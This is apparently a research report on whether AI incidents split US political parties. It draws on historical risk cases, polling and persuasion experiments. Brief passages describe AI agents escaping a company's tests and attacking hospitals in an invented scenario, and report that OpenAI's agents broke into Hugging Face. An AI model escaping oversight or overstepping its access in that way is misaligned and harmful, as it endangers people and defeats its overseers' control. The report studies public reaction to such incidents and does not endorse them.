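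The Senate's 99-1 vote to remove the AI moratorium from the budget bill exaggerates how much the senators agreed, because Cruz voted for removal once his side had lost. Cantwell said the vote would allow work on a new national framework (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*), while many Republicans mainly wanted to protect state authority or state laws on children's safety. Senators could therefore reject the same proposal without agreeing on a replacement. Voters in the two parties were fairly close. In an April 2025 poll reported by the Cobb County Courier, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation of AI.

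The push for preemption continued in December 2025, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws they considered onerous. The Republican governor of Florida and the Democratic governor of California both objected (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). When the White House sent Congress a framework for preemption in March 2026, Blackburn welcomed it as a roadmap, while the Democratic representative Josh Gottheimer said it would leave the industry as "the Wild West" (AP, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026).

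A bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered the industry narrower preemption of state AI laws in exchange for safety requirements. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has been rewriting the bill since the midterms so that stricter state laws would survive, and she may go ahead without Obernolte. At the end of November, no federal statute overrode state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Some Republicans still side with the states, including the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who in December opposed broad preemption but accepted a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

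### Five supposed causes and their counterexamples

People who study these cases often look for features that might explain why the parties did not divide. The table applies five commonly proposed features to the cases. The entries are rough judgements, and readers could dispute several of them.

| Case | Visible harm | Cheap remedy | Industry consent | Expert body already in charge | No link to older disputes | Result |
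|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Partly | Yes, for customers | Yes, from 1986 | Yes | Partly | United, with a challenge in 1995 |
| Aviation safety | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | United |
| Year 2000 problem | No | No | Yes | No | Repairs yes, lawsuits no | United on repairs, briefly split on lawsuits |
| Genetic discrimination | Rarely | Yes | No, for years | Partly | Partly | United, after 13 years |
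| Modified food | No | Labels, yes | Not to state labels | Yes | Mostly | Disputed within both parties |
| Nuclear power | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly divided |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | United |
| State AI moratorium | Partly | Disputed | Industry wanted it | No | No | United against it |

The table is weak evidence of causes because most of its cases are well known for having ended in agreement. Industry's acceptance of regulation in four out of five such cases, for example, would mean little if industry had also accepted it in four out of five cases that divided the parties. A proper test would start with a list of new risks chosen without regard to how they turned out. Without one, the next best check is to look for an exception to each cause.

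Visible harm did not keep the parties from splitting over COVID-19, and the Year 2000 repairs won support before anything had gone wrong. A cheap remedy doesn't guarantee agreement either. Cloth masks cost almost nothing and became a party symbol, while companies spent billions repairing old software without a partisan fight.

Industry support does not always prevent a partisan split, as an amendment to the ozone treaty shows. The Kigali Amendment extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) strongly supported it, as did the main manufacturing and chemical associations, and Congress had already passed a law to phase the chemicals down. The Senate approved the amendment 69–27, but all 27 opponents were Republicans, and only 21 Republicans voted for it (roll call printed with Capito, 2022, in *Treaty Document No. 117-1*).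 According to Georgetown Law's *The Kigali Amendment*, business backing made it easier to win Republican votes. That backing was enough to pass the amendment, but it did not unite the party on a measure about climate change.

An expert body can become part of the conflict over a risk. The CDC was in charge when Americans divided over COVID-19, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's failures were part of the Three Mile Island scandal. No established regulator was responsible for the Year 2000 problem, yet the response to it went relatively smoothly.

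The absence of an older dispute is the best-supported explanation, because the Year 2000 problem allows a comparison within one case. Repairs and lawsuits involved the same danger, companies and deadline, but only the lawsuits divided the parties. There are exceptions. Masks had no party history in the United States before 2020 but still divided the parties, although rules requiring them revived old arguments about government power. The AI moratorium touched old disputes over business regulation and states' rights, but those disputes pulled Republicans in opposite directions.

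What leaders said could also explain most of the cases, though agreement among leaders is part of what needs explaining. The ozone case suggests that timing matters too. Hodel challenged the treaty before Reagan had taken a public position, and DeLay challenged it after the industry had changed its products. A Republican leader who had campaigned against the treaty in 1986, while DuPont still opposed it, might have found many more followers.

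## What makes an AI incident more or less likely to divide the parties

Ozone loss, air crashes and old software differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show what kept the parties together. Better evidence comes from studies where the danger stays almost the same while something else about the issue changes. One compares two vaccines, another presents the same virus in three ways, and a third follows early state laws on AI.

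### Two vaccines against cancer

Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer, hepatitis B in the liver and HPV in the cervix. Federal health officials recommended vaccinating adolescents against both. States across the country required the hepatitis B vaccine for school enrolment with little argument, and more than 90% of 13- and 14-year-olds had received it by the time the HPV vaccine became controversial. After the drug company Merck launched its HPV vaccine, Gardasil, in 2006, legislators in dozens of states proposed requiring it, and the proposals failed in all but one.

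Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments*, attribute much of the difference to Merck's decisions. The company asked for fast-track approval, which at first limited the vaccine to women and girls, and the press ran stories about a "promiscuity" vaccine. Merck also paid Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion, to lobby state legislatures. It agreed to make large contributions to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who then ordered that schoolgirls be vaccinated. After reporters uncovered the contributions, the legislature repealed his order.

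State health boards had added the hepatitis B vaccine to the lists of shots required for school, which they can do without a vote in the legislature. Most parents first heard of the vaccine from their child's doctor. Groups on the religious right had promised not to oppose approval of the HPV vaccine if legislatures didn't make it compulsory. *Key Insight*, from Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, accepts that attitudes to sex and parental authority contributed to the fight over HPV, but points out that those attitudes were also relevant to the hepatitis B vaccine.

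This comparison covers only two vaccines, and they differed in several ways. The HPV vaccine was for girls only, and parents may have thought of hepatitis B less as a sexual disease because it also spreads through blood. In a 2010 experiment that Kahan and Landrum describe, Kahan and other researchers isolated one of the differences by showing people arguments about the HPV vaccine from invented experts whose values the readers could guess. When an expert with a reader's own values defended the view that the reader was inclined to hold, and an expert with opposite values attacked it, readers with different outlooks moved further apart. When the experts swapped positions, the difference between readers disappeared. Kahan adds in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that news reports describing the vaccine as a subject of group conflict also widened the split.

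### The same virus in three news stories

In spring 2016, few Americans had firm views on Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause birth defects, and opinion about it did not yet follow political lines. In *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus*, Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 2,400 adults to read one of three news stories containing the same health advice. One was an ordinary public health report, one opened with an environmental group's warning that global warming could spread the virus, and one opened with an anti-immigration group's warning that illegal immigrants could spread it. The table shows how worried two groups of readers were, in standard deviations above or below the average.

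| Readers' outlook | Public health story | Global warming story | Immigration story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical and individualist (tend to doubt climate change) | −0.20 | −0.49 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian and communal (tend to worry about climate change) | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.05 |

The global warming story widened the gap between the groups from 0.45 to about 0.75, entirely by reducing worry among people who tend to doubt climate change. The other group's worry did not rise. The immigration story reversed the gap, making the hierarchical group the more worried one. A campaigner who links a new danger to a popular cause may therefore make the cause's doubters less worried about the danger without making its believers more worried.

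The stories also affected people's factual beliefs. Readers with above-average scientific understanding were 27 points more likely to falsely believe that Europe was having a Zika outbreak when fear of the virus suited their outlook than when it didn't. Among readers with average understanding, the difference was about 4 points.

The experiment is a limited guide to AI for three reasons. Each story changed the speaker along with the linked issue, so either could have caused the shift. Kahan and colleagues measured cultural outlook rather than party. The stories also had no effect on support for measures against Zika, which most participants already favoured.

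### Partisan triggers in early AI laws

A partisan trigger is a feature of a new issue that sets off existing party loyalties. Jacobson and colleagues name four: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes part of. They looked for these triggers in four AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022.

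A 2019 Idaho bill would have required proof that software for deciding which defendants to release before trial was free of racial bias. Opponents denied that the bias existed. The Republican sponsor dropped the requirement but kept a rule that the public could inspect how the software worked, and the bill passed unanimously. The same year, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required companies to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. A small group of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that required some companies to report applicants' race. The amendment imposed no penalties, so the cost to companies was probably not their only objection.

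Two votes in Colorado show how much witnesses can affect whether an AI issue divides the parties. In 2021 the state regulated the use of AI in insurance pricing. Insurers and chambers of commerce testified on one side, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified on the other. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later six academics testified for limits on facial recognition in schools and policing, only two industry witnesses testified against them, and more Republicans voted in favour than in 2021.

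The survey of legislators also suggests that the policy area affects how much the parties disagree. The table shows the share of legislators who thought the risks of a use of AI outweighed its benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |
| Police use | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Replacing workers | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Personalized recommendations, as on social media | 53% | 48% | 5 |
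| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% | −3 |

With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the margin of error on each gap is about 18 points, so only the first two gaps are clearly real. The survey was emailed to 7,355 legislators, and about 2% responded. The case studies are also limited because they cover only laws that passed, which leaves out any bill that party conflict killed, and because the witnesses, the industry and the policy area all changed between the two Colorado votes.

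### A list to check after an incident

The table combines these findings with the evidence on COVID-19, climate change and blame. The ratings are judgements, and most of the evidence comes from issues other than AI.

| Feature | More likely to divide | Less likely to divide | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The incident** | | | |
| Cause | People dispute what happened | Investigators trace it to one system | Weak |
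| Harm | Falls on one party's voters, or is of a kind the parties judge differently | Falls on both parties' voters and worries both | Moderate for the kind of harm, none for the victims' party |
| Developer's politics | Allied with one party or fighting it | Ties to both or neither | Weak |
| Culprit | An American company or person | Another country | Weak |
| Election | Weeks away | More than a year away | Weak |
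| Party in power | Government has dismissed the danger | Government has warned of it | Moderate |
| Linked issue | One that already divides the parties | One that worries both | Moderate |
| **The response** | | | |
| First speaker | A politician or a party's ally | A doctor, engineer or agency that both sides trust | Moderate |
| Announcement | One party alone | Leaders of both | Moderate |
| Policy tool | A mandate | An incentive or voluntary measure | Mixed |
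| Investigator | The company itself or one party's committee | An independent body | Weak |
| Official advice | Officials reverse it | It stays consistent | Weak |

The evidence for the linked issue comes mainly from the Zika experiment, but the expected effect depends on which issue is linked. Rivalry with China, for example, gives Republicans a reason to play down the danger of AI. In September Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AI's critics were playing into the hands of people who didn't want AI to succeed, possibly including China, according to Financial Express' *'Fear plays into China's hands'* (2026).

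Data centers might have the opposite effect. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) cites a September poll in which 47% of Republicans opposed them. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* cites an August survey in which 75% of Americans opposed them in their own communities. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) presents a poll on AI's environmental effects as a rare point of agreement between the parties. An accident at a data center could therefore turn many Republicans against Trump, who calls the centers a great engine of the economy.

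The best evidence on how the partisan gap varies with the kind of harm is an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Majorities in every party saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. But 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction, a gap of 16 points. The gap was 30 points for greater economic inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans rated a high risk. A change of pollster cannot explain the difference between these gaps, because the same people rated each harm on the same scale.

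Merck's contributions to Perry are the main evidence that a developer's political ties matter. AI companies and investors have spread their money more widely. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes Leading the Future, a network of political funds whose largest named donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. One of its funds supports Democratic candidates and another supports Republicans. Donations to both parties make it harder for either to treat the industry as the other's ally. Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration makes a partisan split more likely, since Trump's supporters could see an accident at the company as a failure by one of his opponents.

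Most of the evidence on how elections, foreign culprits and the party in power affect partisan division comes from COVID-19. Politicians' names seemed to matter more near the 2020 election, and the parties differed only slightly over blaming China. The party in power matters partly because its supporters tend to believe what the government says, which would explain why Republicans were more worried than Democrats about Ebola under Obama but less worried about COVID-19 under Trump.

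A clear cause should make a danger harder to deny, but it may not prevent a partisan split. Scientists identified the coronavirus within weeks, and the parties still split over how dangerous it was.

The vaccine studies show that who speaks in response to a crisis matters. It is less certain that the first speaker matters most, because none of the experiments varied the order in which people heard from each side. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Framing by political advocacy groups may jeopardize public understanding of Zika* reports that the Zika researchers nevertheless urged health agencies to speak quickly, before opinion had formed. The best evidence on joint announcements is the seven-country pandemic experiment, in which plans from a coalition of parties did well.

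Evidence on whether mandates divide the parties is mixed. State legislators divided over formal regulation of AI, and the HPV vaccine met opposition when legislatures tried to require it. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that left–right ideology did not strongly predict which AI rules people wanted, and Republican voters in June supported mandatory safety tests as much as Democrats did. One reason may be that a testing rule binds a few companies, whereas vaccine and mask mandates bound voters themselves.

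The remaining two features have the least evidence behind them. Air safety suggests that independent investigators make a split less likely, though the CDC's expertise did not prevent one over COVID-19. Reversed advice is not enough on its own to cause a split, since Canada's parties stayed close after officials there changed their advice on masks.

### Two invented incidents

Both incidents are hypothetical. In the first, AI agents escape from a company's tests onto the internet in March 2027 and lock the records of 40 hospitals, some in states run by each party. Several patients die. The company identifies the agents as its own within two days, and outside investigators confirm this. The company's founder is a major donor to the president's party, and the president has dismissed fears of AI. Hospital doctors are the first to speak publicly. Governors of both parties then hold a joint briefing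 and offer hospitals money to improve their security.

In the second, ten days before the 2028 presidential election, millions of people hear an AI-forged recording of one candidate planning to destroy ballots. The candidate narrowly loses to the president's party, which has dismissed concerns about such forgeries. The loser is the first to speak about the harm and blames the forgery for the defeat. Officials accuse a foreign government and then withdraw the claim, and nobody can establish who made the recording or with which system. Only the loser's party demands a law requiring everyone to prove their identity before posting audio or video.

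The table applies the list to these two incidents and to two real cases, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the industry's warnings that September.

| Feature | Hospitals (invented) | Forgery (invented) | Hugging Face | September warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Unite | Divide | Unite | Divide |
| Harm | Unite | Divide | Neither | Neither |
| Developer's politics | Divide | Neither | Neither | Divide |
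| Culprit | Divide | Neither | Divide | Neither |
| Election | Unite | Divide | Neither | Divide |
| Party in power | Divide | Divide | Neither | Divide |
| Linked issue | Neither | Divide | Neither | Divide |
| First speaker | Unite | Divide | Unite | Unite |
| Announcement | Unite | Divide | Neither | Divide |
| Policy tool | Unite | Divide | Neither | Divide |
| Investigator | Unite | Neither | Unite | Neither |
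| Official advice | Neither | Divide | Neither | Neither |

The hospital attack should worry both parties about equally. The most likely dispute is over blame, because Democrats could point to the founder's donations and the president's earlier statements. The parties could have split more widely over the danger itself if one party's leaders had spoken first and demanded a ban on advanced AI. The other party would then have had a reason to argue about the ban and, through solution aversion, to doubt the danger.

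Nine of the twelve features suggest that the forgery would divide the parties. The loser's supporters would have a strong motive to believe that AI threatens democracy, and the winner's supporters would have a strong motive to dismiss that claim as an excuse. The features don't show which party would be more alarmed. If the victim were a Republican, Republicans might become the more worried party, much as hierarchical readers became the more worried group after reading the story that linked Zika to immigration.

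### The break-in and the warnings

The list predicts little division over the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, OpenAI traced it to its own agents within days, and METR later investigated. The attack also had no obvious link to an issue that already divided the parties. The October ABC News poll is consistent with this prediction, because majorities in every party saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, the danger the attack most resembled. But the poll came three months later, so it is weak evidence of what people thought in July.

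The September warnings look much more divisive. The election was seven weeks away, Anthropic had already clashed with the administration, and some of the proposed remedies were drastic. Trump's comparison with global warming then linked an unfamiliar danger to an issue that already divided the parties, as one of the Zika stories had done. If readers reacted as they did in the Zika experiment, worry would have fallen among Republicans and stayed the same among Democrats. A few days later, YouGov found a 24-point gap on how serious AI's risks are, but that gap cannot show whether worry changed in this way.

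The list can't reliably account for what a president will decide to say. Trump's posts account for at least two of the seven "divide" entries for September, the party in power and the linked issue. On September 12, executives and researchers had spoken first and the president had not dismissed the incident, so someone using the list would have expected a milder split. The first speakers also seem to have mattered less than Trump, who spoke later. The list is more useful once leaders have responded, but by then there is less time to prevent a split.

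The list also treats each party as a single bloc. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, was working with Democrats on a bill against AI's most catastrophic risks, including its use to make biological weapons. The parties in Congress may therefore have been closer than their voters' answers on "very serious" risks suggest.

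Adding up the entries in a column would be misleading because some features matter more than others and the features are related. A nearby election, for instance, makes a joint announcement less likely. The list also leaves out slower changes, such as the rise in Democratic concern before July, and issue ownership, which was still unsettled. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* showed a significant Democratic advantage on AI a week after another poll had slightly favoured Republicans.

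A fair test would need incidents that were not used to make the list. Researchers could rate each new incident within a day or two, before any poll results by party appear, and publish their prediction. They could then check it against polls that asked the same question before and after the incident.

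## Measures that have narrowed partisan gaps on risk

Researchers have tested several ways to narrow partisan gaps after leaders have taken sides on a danger, mostly in studies of climate change and COVID-19 vaccines. The evidence is strongest for changing who delivers the message, because several teams have run randomized experiments on it and one counted actual vaccinations. Statements of expert consensus and organized deliberation have also done well in large studies, though less consistently. Fewer studies of moral reframing and warnings against politicization have compared the parties.

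### Messengers from the doubting party

A counter-stereotypical messenger argues against the position expected of their own side. Listeners have less reason to suspect a partisan motive, and the messenger's supporters also receive a cue from their own party.

Pink and colleagues (2021), in *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, tested how endorsements from party leaders affected 1,480 Republicans who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. Participants saw leading Republicans endorse the vaccine, leading Democrats endorse it, or a neutral message. The Republican endorsement raised vaccination intentions by 7.0% compared with the Democratic one and by 5.7% compared with the neutral message. People who saw the Democratic endorsement also became less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated. The experiment recruited no Democrats, so it shows a shift within the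 more doubtful party but not whether the partisan gap narrowed.

Because intentions are easier to change than behaviour, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023) measured vaccinations in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*. They made a 27-second video from news clips in which Donald Trump recommended the vaccine. In October 2021 they paid just under $100,000 to show it on YouTube in 1,014 randomly chosen counties where fewer than half of residents had received a vaccine. YouTube showed the advertisement 11.6 million times, often before clips of Fox News hosts.

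Vaccinations rose by an estimated 103 per county, or about one for every dollar spent. But the standard error was 79, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and only in a one-sided test, which assumes the effect can't be negative. It is not significant when the researchers measure the share of people vaccinated and give larger counties more weight.

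Even if the estimate is right, the change was small compared with the gap between the parties. The campaign raised the vaccinated share of the average county by about 0.6 percentage points, when 91% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans had been vaccinated. The effect seemed to grow for about two weeks after the campaign and then shrink until it could not be distinguished from noise. It was larger in counties where Trump had less support. Larsen and colleagues suggest that neighbours in the most conservative places may have discouraged people from acting on the advertisement, and note that crowds of Trump's strongest supporters booed him when he endorsed vaccines that autumn.

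The trial also cannot show that Trump was the reason the video worked, because no county saw a similar advertisement without him. He was still a sensible choice. In a survey from August and September 2021, 40% of unvaccinated Republicans had a great deal of confidence in his advice about the vaccine, compared with 23% for their own doctor and 11% for the scientific community.

Other experiments with Trump as the messenger have had varying results. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (2021), Robertson, Bentele and colleagues studied 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who watched a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" about getting it. But *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, a trial from April 2021, found only mixed evidence that Trump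 was especially persuasive to conservatives.

The timing of an endorsement can reverse its effect. *Endorsements vs. information* found that an endorsement from Trump in October 2020, when he was president and weeks away from an election, cut Americans' intentions to get vaccinated by more than 9 points and pushed the parties apart. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, raised intentions by 5.5 points in both parties. When people saw both endorsements, Trump's no longer lowered intentions. A party leader can therefore reassure his own side while alarming the other. By the time of the YouTube campaign, most Democrats had already been vaccinated and had little reason to react to Trump.

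In *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (2018), Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs gave about 1,300 Americans corrections of false claims about climate science, attributed to Republicans, Democrats or nonpartisan scientists. Corrections attributed to Republicans were the most likely to persuade people to accept the scientific consensus, but a sizeable gap between the parties remained.

Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tried the approach outside a survey, in *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising*. For a month, they showed Republicans in two competitive congressional districts online videos featuring people whom conservatives might trust, such as a retired Air Force general and an evangelical climate scientist. In a survey of 1,600 people, Republicans who lived where the videos ran were several percentage points more likely to accept that climate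 change was happening, human-caused and harmful. The survey measured beliefs at the end of the campaign, so it cannot show whether the change lasted.

### Stating what experts agree on

Many people underestimate how much climate scientists agree, and conservatives underestimate it most. For *Scientific agreement can neutralize politicization of facts* (2018), Sander van der Linden, Anthony Leiserowitz and Edward Maibach told a large American sample that 97% of climate scientists think human-caused global warming is happening. Participants' estimates of the agreement rose, more among conservatives than liberals, which narrowed the gap between the two groups.

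Telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change affects their beliefs more than their support for public action. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested this message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. It corrected their estimates of the consensus and slightly increased their belief in climate change and worry about it, but did not increase their support for public action.

Reassuring people about safety can also help, without naming a politician. *Safety Messaging Boosts Parental Vaccination Intention for Children Ages 5–11* reports that a short message about vaccine safety raised Republican parents' average intention score from 1.10 to 3.13, slightly above Democratic parents' 2.87. This large increase comes from one subgroup of a single study, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

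Consensus messaging would be harder to use for AI, because experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. A truthful message would have to make a narrower claim. For example, Hugging Face, OpenAI and the evaluators at METR all agree that OpenAI's agents carried out the July break-in.

### A weekend of deliberation

A Deliberative Poll surveys a random sample of the public, brings the same people together to discuss the issues with balanced information, and surveys them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known American example, "America in One Room". In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas, where they discussed 47 policy proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. A control group of 844 answered the same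 survey questions at home.

The parties started on opposite sides of 26 proposals, with many people in each at the extreme end of the scale. The table shows average support for some of these proposals before and after the weekend, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 | 4.7 → 2.9 |
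| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 8.9 → 9.1 | 3.7 → 4.5 | 5.2 → 4.5 |
| Cut emissions with taxes or market incentives | 8.0 → 8.2 | 4.2 → 5.2 | 3.8 → 3.0 |
| Mandate zero emissions for cars, trucks and buses | 6.9 → 6.1 | 3.3 → 3.2 | 3.7 → 2.9 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 → 3.2 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.1 → 3.3 |

The weekend narrowed partisan gaps much more on immigration than on the environment. On the five immigration proposals that had divided the parties, the average gap fell by about a third, from 3.8 points to 2.5. On the six environmental ones, it fell by less than a tenth, from 4.1 to 3.7, and two of the gaps grew slightly. The gap on vehicle emissions narrowed because Democrats became less supportive while Republicans hardly moved, which is not the result an organizer would want if the aim were for both parties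 to take climate change more seriously.

The Deliberative Poll's design explains some of the shift in opinion. Participants gave their final answers in confidential questionnaires and never voted as a group, which reduced the pressure to conform. They also encountered the other side's best arguments, which they may rarely have heard before. Fishkin and colleagues point to earlier Deliberative Polls in which people who only received information changed their minds little or not at all.

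Deliberation also made supporters of the two parties dislike each other less. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports that about a year later, participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted. It attributes this to greater political engagement, which is separate from whether the parties' policy views stayed closer.

The main drawback is scale. Organizers can fly 500 people to Dallas, but other voters will still hear about the issue from their usual sources. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an automated, AI-assisted moderator can run such discussions online with similar results.

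### Moral reframing and warnings

Moral reframing means arguing for a position using values that its doubters already hold. *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) found that environmental messages mostly appeal to care and the prevention of harm, which liberals tend to stress. In one experiment, 308 people read an environmental message about harm, one about purity and contamination, or nothing about the environment. Conservatives who read about contamination held environmental attitudes close to those of liberals. The sample was small, and the researchers measured attitudes right after the reading.

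*Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Toby Bolsen and James Druckman, 2015) tested warnings and corrections as responses to claims that science is politicised. Americans read about either carbon nanotubes, an unfamiliar material, or fracking for gas. A statement of scientific consensus raised support for the technology, but not when people also read that politics influences most scientific work. Warning people beforehand to ignore such claims about the science in question largely restored the effect. Correcting the claims afterwards was less effective, and the result depended more on how hard people were trying to be accurate. The study mainly measured overall support, so it suggests a way to prevent a partisan gap more than a way to close one.

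If the same holds for AI, a warning that politicians may dismiss an investigation is best given before the investigators report. A warning given after the hoax posts of September 2026 would be closer to a correction.

### Two large comparisons

Small experiments by different teams are hard to compare because each uses its own sample and questions. Two projects avoided this problem by testing many measures at once.

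*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel et al., 2024) tested 25 short treatments on 32,059 Americans. Twenty-three reduced animosity toward the other party, by up to 10.5 points on a 100-point scale. The most successful showed participants sympathetic people with different politics or stressed an identity that both sides share. Some effects were still detectable two weeks later. Only six treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices and only five reduced support for partisan violence, so reducing animosity did not reliably change other political attitudes.

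*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 short treatments on 59,440 people in 63 countries, including a statement of scientific consensus and a moral appeal to authority, purity and loyalty. Making climate change feel closer to home raised belief the most, by 2.3%, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. None of the treatments got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and several led them to do less.

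The effects were also largely confined to people who were not climate sceptics. A measure like that can widen a partisan gap because it raises average concern without changing sceptics' views.

### Why people can like each other more and still disagree

Evidence suggests that reducing hostility between the parties does not necessarily bring them closer on climate change or AI. In a series of experiments, David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood (2023) reduced or increased people's dislike of the other party and found no evidence that this changed how readily people adopted their own party's policies or how they perceived objective conditions.

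Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, found much the same with conversations about a single issue. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political topic and discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers randomized which party the chatbot claimed to support and whether it agreed with the participant. Compared with an agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party, an agreeing chatbot from the other party reduced affective polarization by 5.3 points, or 11%. It also reduced the distance participants perceived between the parties on the issue by 19%, but did not change participants' own positions.

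Affective polarization also fell, by 3.1 points, among people whose own side's chatbot disagreed with them, mainly because they felt colder toward their own party. When Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later, all but one of the effects had disappeared.

A Republican may come to see Democrats as decent people and still trust Trump's judgement about AI over theirs. To change that Republican's estimate of the danger from AI, a message has to change what they think the evidence shows or whose account of it they trust. Lower animosity could still help indirectly by making people more willing to listen to a speaker from the other party, but these experiments showed no sign of that in the time they covered.

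### Duration, behaviour and opposition

Most of these studies stopped measuring within hours of the treatment. The table shows what each one measured and how long its effect is known to have lasted.

| Study | Outcome | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Pink and colleagues | Intention to get vaccinated | Same survey |
| Larsen and colleagues | Vaccinations | Peak about two weeks after the campaign, then too noisy to detect |
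| Goldberg and colleagues | Beliefs about climate change | End of a one-month campaign |
| Feinberg and Willer | Environmental attitudes | Same session |
| Fishkin and colleagues | Support for policies | End of the weekend |
| Voelkel and colleagues | Partisan animosity | Two weeks, some effects remaining |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | Beliefs, policy support and a task that paid for trees | Same session |
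| Kim and colleagues | Animosity and perceived distance | At least four weeks, almost nothing remaining |

The opinions that Fox News viewers formed by watching CNN for a month faded, so advocates would probably have to repeat their message for as long as the opposing message continued.

The effects are also small compared with the gap that opened over AI. If a good advertisement reached a third of all Republicans and persuaded 5% of those viewers to call AI's risks very serious, the share of Republicans who say so would rise by less than 2 points. The gap in the Economist's September 2026 poll was 24 points.

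Few of the studies tested a message while a party leader was publicly attacking it. Tappin and colleagues came closest when they found that people kept responding to arguments their own leader rejected, but nobody in that experiment attacked the person making the argument. Such attacks can make a message less persuasive. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* found that telling people ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive on economic policy. It was still persuasive, so a hostile leader may weaken a warning without cancelling it.

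### Tests on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether any of these measures narrows the partisan gap on catastrophic AI risk. The closest randomized evidence is an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, which was about jobs and did not name a party.

The most relevant test is qualitative. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions to a script about AI risk. On July 28 and 29, the script supported its claim of catastrophic risk by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on August 13 and 20, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack on Hugging Face. Most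 participants had not heard of the attack, many were horrified, and both conservatives and liberals found the future dangers plausible.

The executives were the wrong kind of unexpected messenger to rely on. They argued against what people expect of their industry, but that gave conservatives no signal about where their own side stood, and a concrete event had more effect.

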